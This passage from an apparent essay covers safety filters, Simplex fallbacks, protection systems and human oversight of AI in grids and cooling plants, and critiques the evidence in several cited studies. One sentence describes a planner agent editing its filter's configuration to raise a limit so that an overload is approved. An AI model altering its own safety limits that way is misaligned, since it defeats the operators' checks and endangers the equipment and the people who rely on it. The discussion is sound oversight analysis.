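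Suppose the tank has a valve that responds at once, and customers draw 2 cubic metres a minute, so that d*V*/d*t* = *q* − 2. Let *h* = 100 − *V*, the space left in the tank, and κ(*h*) = 0.1*h*. The condition becomes

*q* ≤ 2 + 0.1(100 − *V*)

If the planner keeps requesting 5 cubic metres a minute, the filter passes the request unchanged until the tank holds 70 cubic metres. It allows 4 when the tank holds 80, 3 at 90, and 2 at 100, which is the rate at which customers draw water. The remaining space shrinks by about a tenth each minute but never reaches zero. If a disturbance pushes the volume to 102, the filter allows only 1.8, so the level falls.

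Ames and colleagues prove the general result. A plant that starts in the safe set stays there, and one pushed outside moves back. The proof assumes that the model is right, that *h* is smooth and its slope is never zero on the edge of the safe set, that the commands change smoothly enough with the state, and that some command always satisfies the condition. The last assumption fails with the slow valve because the controller can't cut the inflow fast enough near the limit. The barrier would have to depend on the flow as well as the volume, as the formula with *q*(*q* − 1)/2 does.

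The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously. If the filter updates only every 15 minutes, it allows an inflow of 3 when the tank holds 90, and the tank reaches 105 before the next update. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) derives conditions that account for the time between updates.

### When the model or the sensor is wrong

The tank's filter assumes that customers draw 2 cubic metres a minute. If they stop and the filter isn't updated, it will keep letting water in until the volume reaches 120. An engineer could plan for the worst case and assume no outflow, which gives *q* ≤ 0.1(100 − *V*). The tank then can't overfill, but while customers draw 2, it can't fill beyond 80 either, so a fifth of it goes unused. A reliable flow meter on the outlet would recover most of that capacity.

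Predictive filters that look many steps ahead have a similar weakness. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small differences between the plant and its model can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution because it can relax the limits, with a penalty for doing so. This calculation steers the plant back to where the original filter works. Predictive filters also usually assume that sensors measure the plant's complete state, an assumption that *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* tries to avoid.

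If the tank's gauge reads 3 cubic metres too low, the volume settles at 103. Engineers who know the largest possible error can lower the limit by that amount, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) develops barrier functions for uncertain measurements. A stuck gauge is worse. If it sticks at 90, the filter keeps allowing an inflow of 3, and the tank reaches its limit ten minutes later even though every command passed the check.

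### The Grid2Op experiment of April 2026

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a one-step filter in the Grid2Op simulator and described safety as a hard constraint that holds regardless of the quality of the policy. The design had four variants:

- a single learned policy without a filter
- the filter added to a single policy
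- a two-level policy without a filter
- the two-level policy with the filter

All training used PPO on a grid with 14 buses, or junctions. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, about 17 hours of simulated time if each step is five minutes, compared with four weeks in the experiments by Manczak and de Mol and their colleagues. The table gives averages over 30 episodes of normal operation and 20 episodes with a forced line outage. Peak loading is the highest load on any line as a fraction of that line's limit, and a veto is one intervention by the filter.

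| Test on the 14-bus grid | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Single policy, no filter | 164.3 | 0.92 | – | 1,820.4 |
| Normal | Single policy with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | – | 2,411.7 |
| Normal | Random actions with filter | 102.1 | 0.96 | – | 611.2 |
| Outage | Single policy, no filter | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 | – |
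| Outage | Single policy with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 | – |
| Outage | Two-level policy with filter | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 | – |
| Outage | Two-level policy with "CBF" filter | 200.0 | 0.83 | 0 | – |

The last row comes from a separate comparison that probably used the same outage test, since its figures for the ordinary filter are identical. CBF stands for control barrier function, but Malik gives no such function, so it isn't clear how the CBF filter differs from the ordinary one.

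The single policy survived three times as long after an outage with the filter as without it, but these results don't support the claim of hard safety. Even with the filter on, peak loading after an outage averaged 14 percent above the limit the filter was supposed to enforce. In normal operation, filtered random actions survived 62 fewer steps than the unfiltered learned policy. If the filter guaranteed safety under any policy, the random actions should have lasted to the end too.

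One reason is that Malik's equation for the grid includes disturbances such as outages and changes in demand, but the filter's prediction leaves them out. Another is that a filter can veto an action without having a safe replacement. Malik's descriptions of what happens after a veto are inconsistent. In the main text, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes the test, chosen from a short list that includes changes to generator output. A later passage says it substitutes a "conservative fallback action". In the appendix, it does nothing, and the only other actions available are to disconnect single lines.

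Doing nothing can be unsafe. Suppose a line is at 97 percent of its limit and rising demand will take it to 101 percent. The policy proposes a switching action that would take it to 103 percent. If the filter blocks that action and does nothing else, the rising demand will still overload the line.

The threshold also varies. It is typically 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix, so an action with a predicted loading of 0.99 would pass only under the main text's description.

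The two-level policy survived every outage episode, and the filter intervened only once in every four episodes, so the policy was probably the main reason for the result. Malik doesn't report how the policy performed after an outage without the filter, which is the comparison needed to show what the filter contributed.

Malik then moved the trained controllers to other grids without retraining them.

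| New grid | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed grid | Transferred controller | 190.2 | 0.84 | 0.1 | 3,166.7 |
| Large grid, first test | Transferred controller | 200.0 | 0.87 | 10.0 | 10,618.8 |
| Large grid, comparison | Single policy, no filter | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 | – |
| Large grid, comparison | Filter only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 | – |
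| Large grid, comparison | Two-level policy, no filter | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 | – |
| Large grid, comparison | Two-level policy with filter | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 | – |

Malik concludes that a single policy is not enough to control a grid safely. But on the large grid, all four variants survived to the end, and the single policy without a filter had almost the same peak loading as the full system. The test was too easy to separate them, and a repeat with line outages would be more informative. The filter did seem to reduce peak loading for the two-level policy, from 0.98 to 0.87.

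There are other reasons for caution. Malik doesn't report how much the results varied between episodes. The paper describes the large grid as having 118 buses in one passage and 59 lines in another, although connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. It still contains a note about inserting the figures, so it may be an unfinished draft.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Malik's filter lacked a replacement that engineers knew to be safe. The Simplex architecture provides one by pairing an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The baseline can be less capable than the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that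 it only has to maintain or restore safety.

A third component, the decision module, chooses between them. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller, starting from that state, can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. Before each step, the module checks whether the advanced controller's command could break a limit during the step or leave the plant in a state that isn't recoverable. If so, the baseline takes over. A plant that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states. For the tank with the slow valve, the baseline could be a program that closes the valve, and it would take over as soon as the planner commanded an inflow of 5.

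The module needs a model of the plant, the set of recoverable states, and a bound on how far the state can move in one step. It doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so developers can retrain a neural network controller every day without repeating the proof.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied Simplex to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with its own power sources. A neural network controlled the voltage from a set of solar panels, which had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. A conventional droop controller served as the baseline, and the decision module used a barrier function for that controller to decide when to switch to it. The module predicted the function's value one step ahead, subtracted the largest possible prediction error, and switched if the result was zero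 or less. It also switched if the state might leave the range in which that error bound was valid.

To test the module, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched at an average of 492.1 volts, about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have passed the 494.4-volt limit. The neural network never triggered a switch in the ordinary runs. With only the solar panels connected, it reached the target voltage in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the baseline. So the module could act late enough to leave the faster controller running nearly all the time.

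The proof applies to a mathematical model. In that configuration, the model's voltages differed from those in the more detailed simulator by at most 0.08 percent. The module switched 0.46 percent below the limit, so this difference was small compared with the margin. A real microgrid could differ from both the model and the simulator.

Simplex also fails if the baseline controller or decision module doesn't run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes. If all three components share a computer, one crash can stop them all. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks commands while the system runs, which relaxes the requirement to verify the baseline controller in advance. In one of its case studies, neural networks occasionally produced unsafe commands but still prevented collisions between simulated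 F-16 fighters.

Cooling plants that revert to their ordinary rules have the same layout as Simplex but lack its guarantee, since those rules also sometimes broke limits in the Trane trials.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a training flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system uses one fixed manoeuvre because that is easier to verify and pilots already know it from training.

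### Protection systems

A protection system has to work even when everything above it has failed. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes two kinds of protection. A trip detects that the plant has passed a set point and puts it into a safe state, which should normally stay in force until someone resets the trip. An interlock blocks a dangerous action, whether it comes from an operator or a control program, and releases when the dangerous condition ends.

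A trip needs a working sensor, a threshold and a working actuator, but no forecast and no information about the planner. The equipment also needs a safe state to move to and enough time to get there. Cutting the power is enough to stop a pump from overfilling a tank, but emergency cooling needs power and water after the trip, so those supplies become part of the protection system.

Layers of protection only lower the probability of failure. HSE usually assumes that an operator fails to take the right action about once in 10 times when it is needed, or once in 100 at best. If an operator fails once in 10 times, a trip fails once in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 1,000 times. But if both depend on one gauge that is wrong in 1 emergency out of 200, both fail about once in 170 times, mostly because of the gauge. Google's two layers of checks on cooling commands likewise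 add less protection if both use the same faulty reading.

HSE says that protection systems should be sufficiently independent of control systems, for example by using separate sensors and wiring and different types of technology. The 61508 Association (2023), named after the international standard for such protection systems, warns that independence is harder to demonstrate when the control and protection programs run on the same processor.

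An accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005 shows how separate safeguards can fail together. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites, describes a petrol tank whose level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The gauge's three alarms could not sound because its reading stayed below the levels that triggered them. The tank also had an independent switch that should have closed the inlet valves. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers left it off, apparently because they thought it was there to prevent tampering.

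Petrol started to overflow from the tank at Buncefield at 5:37. *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (Process Engineering, 2006) gives a filling rate of 550 cubic metres an hour, which means about 1,400 cubic metres had entered the tank while the gauge showed no change. The vapour exploded just after 6:00, injuring more than 40 people. A safety filter that relied on this gauge would have allowed the inflow to continue even as the tank overflowed.

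A plausibility check could have caught the fault, since the level in a tank should rise as it fills. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, notes that the gauge software could compare the level's expected movement with its actual movement and raise an alarm if the two differed. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for the tank that night.

### The people who set the limits

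People switch off safeguards that interrupt them too often, so tight limits and large margins aren't always safer. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn off the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Its designers ranked their requirements accordingly: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions.

Researchers tested when the system should act in 1995 by having pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots rated the timing and their own anxiety after each run. The researchers decided to count a recovery as unnecessary if it started more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. The timing of the recovery that saved the unconscious student in 2016 was therefore based on other pilots' judgements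 from two decades earlier. Pilots also kept some control during flight, since they could interrupt a recovery, select smaller safety margins for low flying or turn the system off.

The microgrid's controller acts about 300 times a second, too fast for anyone to follow, but whoever chose the 3 percent voltage limit helped determine when control would be taken from the neural network. The engineer who assumes no outflow from the water tank has decided that customers will do without a fifth of the storage. Like the facility managers in the cooling trials, these people influence commands that nobody will see.

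Choosing a limit also means weighing a larger safety margin against its cost. Lowering a grid's threshold from 1.0 to 0.98 leaves more room for a sudden rise in demand, but operators may have to pay for redispatch more often. Programmers can implement either threshold, but they have no special standing to decide how much customers should pay for the extra margin.

HSE counts parameter settings as part of a safety system's software, so a change to a limit needs the same care as a change to the program. This matters more when the planner is an agent with a tool that can edit the filter's configuration, because the agent can then raise ρ_max to 1.2 and the filter will approve a 15 percent overload.

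## At which points can people keep the decision?

People who set a planner's limits decide in advance, while an operator who takes over after a failure has to decide at the last moment. People can also hold authority at several other points. These points require different knowledge and very different amounts of time.

| Where the authority sits | Example | What the person must know | Rough time needed |
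|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what may be automated | Whether an AI may rearrange substations without approval | How the system can fail, what the fallback can handle, who would suffer | Months to years |
| Choosing objectives | How to weigh spare line capacity against cost | What each outcome is worth, and to whom | Weeks to months |
| Setting limits | The highest permitted water temperature | What the equipment tolerates, how large the prediction errors are | Days to months |
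| Approving a plan | Tomorrow's grid layouts | The forecast, the alternatives, how the plan copes with a failure | Tens of minutes to hours |
| Approving each action | Opening one busbar coupler | The current state, the action's effects, anything the software lacks | Minutes per action |
| Watching with a veto | Stopping a setpoint change before it takes effect | The same, plus what the planner is about to do | Seconds to minutes, with constant attention |
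| Switching modes | Returning a plant to its ordinary rules | Signs of bad performance, whether the fallback is ready | Minutes |
| Taking over after a failure | Running a plant by hand when its planner crashes | The plant's state and how to run it manually | Minutes, often without warning |

Someone choosing the maximum temperature doesn't need to know how hot the building is this afternoon, but an operator taking over control does. Watching with a veto can be as hard as approving each action, because the watcher has to work out what the planner is about to do while there is still time to stop it.

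People's authority can move up the table as automation increases. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a design that railways are exploring, in which an AI system detects a delay, chooses how to reschedule the trains and carries out the changes. Supervisors review the system's performance and adjust settings such as the delay thresholds and the criteria for giving trains priority, but they don't approve individual changes.

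Taking over can be awkward even for a skilled operator. In the late 1970s, researchers at MIT were developing a remotely controlled mechanical arm that could run short programs, such as unscrewing a nut. The operator could take over by pulling the control stick, but by then the stick and the arm could be in different positions, and someone had to resolve the mismatch before work could continue. A cooling plant has a similar problem if the AI has set the water to 47°F and the fallback's setpoint is 42°F. Making an AI easier to switch off than on, as at the Trane sites, makes sense only if the fallback can handle conditions at that moment.

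### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from the same field. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and ranked ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later restated the list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, roughly as follows.

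| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
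| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

TenneT's GridOptions tool is at level 3 because it offers a shortlist, and Google's first cooling system was at level 4. Advisory mode covers levels 2 to 5, and closed-loop mode starts at level 6. A shorter scale from 1995, by Endsley and Kiris, also separates these two modes. According to a summary by MITRE, a US research organisation, a person must agree before the system acts at their "consensual" level, but can only veto at the "monitored" level.

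Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that designers can automate each part of a job to a different degree. They separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

| Arrangement | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator picks a water setpoint without AI | Sensors | Person | Person | Low-level controller |
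| Google's first cooling system | Sensors | AI | AI recommends, person vets | Person |
| GridOptions | Grid data and forecasts | Software | Person picks from a shortlist | Person |
| Closed-loop cooling | Sensors | AI | AI | Low-level controller |

It's hard to say which of the two arrangements is more automated, because each automates a part that the other leaves to a person. Someone can also keep the final decision and still lose influence, as with TenneT's shortlist. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting GridOptions users enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, which would give operators back some of the analysis.

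Parasuraman and colleagues propose choosing the level of automation for each function by first considering its effect on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They reason that automation changes what people do and doesn't just take work away. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad outcome would be.

A more basic objection to ordered levels is that they treat control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the machine gains, the person loses. A water tank is a counterexample. An operator who moves the valve by hand will hold the water level badly, but one with an automatic controller can choose a water level and get it. The added automation gives the person more control over the result.

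A level number also doesn't show whether people and computers share a task (work on it at the same time) or trade it (hand it over). Suppose an operator is rearranging a substation while an AI adjusts generators to relieve the same line. The AI may be at level 7 for the generators and level 1 for the substation, but these numbers don't show the main risk, that the two actions interfere with each other.

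Splitting the job into four functions doesn't fully show where people can keep the decision. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match practice. They want research to move away from artificial laboratory tasks. The levels are still a useful shorthand for who has to act before a command takes effect, but they are a much weaker basis for predicting whether that person will do the job well.

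### Oversight modes

Recent proposals use fewer categories. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four modes for AI in critical infrastructure:

- *Human-out-of-the-loop*: the AI acts within set safety constraints and no person takes part in routine operation. They assign this mode to routine work and to responses within milliseconds, such as balancing load on a grid.
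- *Human-on-the-loop*: the AI acts while a person watches and can interrupt it or take control. They suggest it for steady operation and for predicting maintenance needs.
- *Human-in-the-loop*: the AI can't carry out a high-impact action until a person approves it. Restoring service after an outage is one of their examples.
- *Human-in-command*: people set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation, and the AI works inside them. They recommend this for crises and disaster recovery.

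Sharma and Pursiainen regard the difference between on-the-loop and in-the-loop control as the crucial one, because in-the-loop control requires a person's approval and so makes that person part of the decision. They also expect one plant to run several modes at once or switch between them. This is sensible, and human-in-command isn't really an alternative to the other three modes, since people choose the goals and limits in all of them.

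Sharma and Pursiainen's use of human-in-command for crises is harder to defend. They acknowledge that people under stress make more mistakes, notice less and tolerate less complexity, so a crisis is a bad time to start working out goals and limits. If people are to be in command during a blackout, they need to have written most of the rules beforehand and practised using them. Sharma and Pursiainen call for simulator training and exercises, but their scheme is a conceptual argument that they did not test on operators.

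The EU-funded AI4REALNET project developed a different set of modes with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three. Under *AI-assisted full human control*, the AI gathers and analyses information and may suggest actions, but a person carries them out. Under *joint human–AI decision-making*, the person and the AI can both observe, decide and act, so they need two-way communication to keep track of who is doing what. Under *full AI-based control*, a person combines simple automatic functions to complete a task without having to intervene in the functions themselves. If something fails, the system must be able to reduce automation and give people detailed control.

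On a railway, joint decision-making could mean that a dispatcher proposes a new route for a late train and the AI checks its effect on other trains. The AI could also propose the route, and the dispatcher could check it against facts that the software lacks. Sharma and Pursiainen's scheme has no equivalent, since in all four of its modes the person either supervises the AI or is not involved.

Mussi and colleagues describe a similar range of options for air traffic. Supervisors currently decide by themselves when to split a block of airspace into smaller sectors or merge several into one. An AI system could recommend the change, make it once a supervisor consents, or make it and let the supervisor revise it afterwards. Mussi and colleagues say it is still unclear how much human oversight is feasible.

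Grid operators have little experience with joint decisions. GridOptions offers only the first of the three modes, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues think it should prove reliable and understandable before operators try anything more advanced. Koster studied how such tools could move towards joint decisions, with screens that change with the urgency of the situation. According to CORDIS, the EU's service for publishing research results, AI4REALNET cast the human as a "director" of cooperating agents and drew up 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. LF Energy's AINETUS, an open-source project that grew out of this work, is still at the sandbox stage, and its stated aim is to support operators' decisions.

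### The last time to decide

Whether any of these modes is possible depends on the clock. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before the deadline:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time

The lead time is how long the action takes to work once someone has started it. Suppose an overload alarm sounds at 14:00, and the line will disconnect automatically at 14:10 unless the load falls. If switching takes two minutes, the last time to decide is 14:08. An agent that needs three minutes to find and check a plan will have one ready at 14:03, which leaves the operator five minutes to review it. If *D* is the time from the alarm to the deadline, *L* the lead time and *C* the computing time, the time for review is

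*R* = *D* − *L* − *C*

Small changes make a big difference to *R*. The figures below are illustrative.

| Response to the ten-minute overload | Lead time (min) | Computing (min) | Left for review (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, one plan | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Switching, operator asks for a second plan | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Switching, crew on site needs 3 minutes to move clear | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Switching, plan prepared the evening before | 2 | 0 | 8 |
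| Changing a generator's output | 15 | 3 | −8 |

In the last row, the operator would have had to start the action at 13:55, before the alarm, which is possible only when acting on a forecast. Grid operators therefore distinguish preventive actions, which they plan ahead, from remedial actions, which they take once a problem appears. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) notes that switching is quick but starting up generation can take hours.

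Marot and colleagues, who worked at the French grid operator RTE, give an example with two areas. At 7:00 an operator sees forecasts of a possible incident in area 2 at about 8:30 and another in area 1 at about 9:00. Area 2 has one preventive action, which the operator must start within a couple of minutes. Area 1 has three possible actions with different lead times. If the operator waits, a simulation at 8:00 shows that the problem in area 1 has gone away, so any action taken there at 7:00 would have been wasted. The forecast for area 2 might be just as unreliable, but there the operator can't wait to find out. Waiting until the last moment to decide gives the best forecast but leaves no time to review the plan.

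Some disturbances last only seconds. For example, suppose a large generator fails, and after ten seconds the frequency will have fallen far enough for relays to start disconnecting customers. If the reserves take six seconds to deliver enough power, the last time to decide is four seconds after the failure. An operator who needs 30 seconds to read the alarm and approve a response would be 26 seconds too late. A faster computer wouldn't help, because *R* is too short even if *C* is zero.

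For such events, people have to decide beforehand how strongly the governors respond, how much reserve to pay for, and which customers to disconnect if the reserves fall short. Engineers and regulators can spend months on these choices and can change them after studying the last disturbance. When a relay cuts off a particular district, it is carrying out a decision that somebody made, perhaps a year earlier.

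### Approve every action, or step in by exception?

Where there is time for approval, it lets operators use information the software may lack, such as that a maintenance crew is working at the substation. Approval also makes it clear who is responsible. Marot and colleagues argue that running a grid requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, and that only people can reasonably provide these today. Mussi and colleagues call a human-in-the-loop design essential for preventing critical failures.

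Another argument comes from a human-factors design standard by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. It holds that people can't stay aware of a system's state by watching passively, so they need meaningful tasks at every level of automation. Without them, people may respond more slowly in an emergency and eventually lose their skills. Sharma and Pursiainen's table labels the on-the-loop supervisor "passive", the condition the standard warns against.

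The first argument for having people step in only by exception is that reviewing every decision takes too long. If a careful review takes two minutes, reviewing all 288 sets of commands that a cooling planner issues each day would take 9.6 hours. Most reviews would end in approval, so the operator would have good reason to skim. Marot and colleagues report that grid operators already struggle with dozens of screens and more alarms than they can put in order.

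Marot and colleagues propose replacing the stream of alarms with a list of tasks, an approach they call hypervision. Each task includes the problem, its priority, the time remaining, the likely cause and the available actions. An operator could then spend ten minutes on one difficult overload instead of two minutes on each of five routine ones. They suggest trying this first on time-consuming routine tasks, so that operators can get used to the assistant where a mistake would do little harm.

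Supervision by exception relies on the software to recognise the exceptions, and planning software working from a wrong demand forecast may detect nothing unusual to report. This kind of supervision can also leave the supervisor idle. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes how automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. A white paper by NERC, quoted by the American Public Power Association, warns against adopting AI to avoid human involvement and calls for operators to be able to question the accuracy of its responses in real time.

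Approval and a veto lead to the same result if the operator answers in time and makes the same judgement, but they differ when nobody answers. In the overload example, if the operator is busy on the phone at 14:08, the switching doesn't happen under an approval rule and the line disconnects, while under a veto the switching goes ahead.

Which default is better depends on three quantities. Let *N* be the loss if nobody acts, *B* the loss if a bad plan goes ahead, and *p* the probability that the plan is bad. If a good plan costs nothing, an unanswered request for approval costs *N*, while an unused veto costs *pB* on average. The veto is the better default when

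*pB* < *N*

If 2 percent of plans are bad, requiring approval is a better default than allowing a veto only when a bad plan would do more than 50 times as much harm as doing nothing. For an overload that is about to disconnect a line and perhaps start a cascade, a veto will often be the better default. But if an AI proposes a change that would save $5 of cooling energy and could cause $100,000 of damage to servers if wrong, a veto is better only if fewer than 1 in 20,000 such proposals are bad. The case for requiring approval can therefore be stronger for a small optional saving than for an emergency action.

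Closed-loop cooling can still make sense because limits, local checks and the fallback greatly reduce *B*. The weak point in the calculation is *p*, which engineers can estimate for ordinary days but hardly at all for situations they haven't seen.

### Do the usual criteria settle it?

Sharma and Pursiainen list factors that should guide the choice of mode, including the time available, the consequences of error and the operator's mental load. Mussi and colleagues would give AI the tasks that need speed and precision, and leave those that need ethical judgement or an understanding of context to people. These criteria are reasonable starting points, but each is hard to apply to a real decision.

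A lack of time can rule out human approval, but it doesn't mean the automatic response is a good one. The time available also depends partly on the company's choices. A line with plenty of spare capacity may never overload after a failure, while a heavily used one may leave the operator ten minutes to act. A company that runs its equipment closer to the limit to save money gives its operators less time to decide, so it shouldn't treat the lack of time as unavoidable. Preparing plans in advance gives operators more time to decide, as the eight-minute row in the table shows.

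Whether a mistake is reversible in practice depends on how quickly harm builds up. If a bad setpoint would overheat a server hall in 20 minutes, an alarm sounds after five, and correcting the setpoint takes ten, the operator can reverse the mistake in time. If the mistake was to stop a chiller, and a rule like Trane's prevents it from restarting for two hours, the operator can reverse the command but not in time to protect the servers. On a grid, closing a busbar coupler again won't reconnect lines that a cascade has already disconnected.

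The criteria of consequence and time conflict. Sharma and Pursiainen want a person to approve high-consequence actions, but they also assign the prevention of cascading electrical failures to full automation, and few actions on a grid matter more. They argue that people are too slow for this task and accept full automation provided that the system's design ensures safety. In effect, they give time priority over consequence. When people can't check an action as it happens, high consequences are a reason for them to do more checking beforehand, through tests and limits.

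People seem better suited to new situations, since learned systems tend to fail outside the conditions they trained on. But a person or system has to notice that a situation is new, and a planner's own measure of uncertainty can miss it. The operator may also be unprepared. Marot and colleagues cite the "ironies of automation", the argument that people need more skill and a lighter workload to handle the difficult cases that automation leaves to them, while over-reliance on it erodes their expertise. Handing an unfamiliar situation to someone who hasn't run the plant manually for a year could be worse than switching to a simple, tested fallback.

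Who would be harmed is a different sort of criterion because it helps determine which person should decide. If a railway's AI gives high-speed trains priority over freight, the delays fall on freight customers, and a dispatcher's approval of each change doesn't give those customers a say. The same problem arises when a grid disconnects some districts before others. A data-centre owner may gain the energy savings from a planner with smaller safety margins while its tenants bear the risk of overheated servers. These choices belong at the top of the table, in the objectives and limits, where the people affected or a regulator acting for them have time to object.

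Deciding what may be automated is the clearest case for human control. This decision doesn't have to be made within minutes, it affects people outside the control room, and it can be hard to reverse once operators have lost the skills to run the plant without the AI. It also includes who may change the limits or switch the AI back on, so an AI planner with access to those settings has more authority than its level of automation suggests.

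A designer can assign each decision sensibly to a person or the AI and still leave the operator with a bad job. Automating whatever is fast and routine, for example, could leave the operator with a few approvals a day, long stretches of watching, and an emergency every year or two. Mussi and colleagues argue that the tasks left to people have to form a sensible role, in which people understand why they are doing each task and how it relates to what the AI does.

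## Can operators catch the automation's mistakes?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned about jobs made up of a few approvals, long stretches of watching and a rare emergency. She was writing about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it can't handle a situation. Both tasks get harder as the automation improves, because it takes away the ordinary work through which people learned to run the plant.

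### What operators lose

When experienced operators move a process to a new level by hand, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot and swing around the target because they misjudge the size and timing of each correction. That judgement fades without use, so an operator who ran a plant well ten years ago but has only watched a screen since may control it like a beginner when taking over during a fault. If the plant responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or a clumsy correction.

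Loss of skill affects diagnosis and scheduling as well as manual control. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had gained by running them manually, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Situation awareness means knowing what state the plant is in, what that implies, and where the plant is heading. It takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a failed planner doesn't have that time. In the ten-minute line overload described earlier, the operator had five minutes to review a plan.

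Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the automation's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, such as missing an overheating server hall because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as opening the wrong busbar coupler because the software recommended it.

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself stops working, and in an Ohio control room before the 2003 blackout, nobody did for over an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

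Bainbridge's most serious objection is that people may be unable, even in principle, to check the automation. If a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than people do, a person can't verify them by working them out again. The planner in the Trane trials sorted through about 100,000 candidate actions in a minute. An operator can only judge whether the chosen action looks acceptable, and a good plan can look as strange as a bad one. Google's planner saved energy in winter by using unusually cold water, and a policy of overriding anything unfamiliar would have blocked this.

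*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument rather than an experiment. The half-hour limit on attention comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, but control-room staff also answer phones, plan maintenance and deal with alarms. Researchers have to measure how much automation harms these operators' performance when it fails.

### The lumberjack effect

The best-known attempt to do so is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, which covered 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains the idea being tested as the higher the tree, the harder it falls: more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but make things worse when it fails.

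Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A design counts as more automated if it takes over more of a given function, or if it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. The experiments measured performance in very different ways, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported effect sizes. So the researchers ranked the designs within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Leaving ties aside, it is

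τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four designs make six pairs. If the more automated design did better in five of them and worse in one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
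| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
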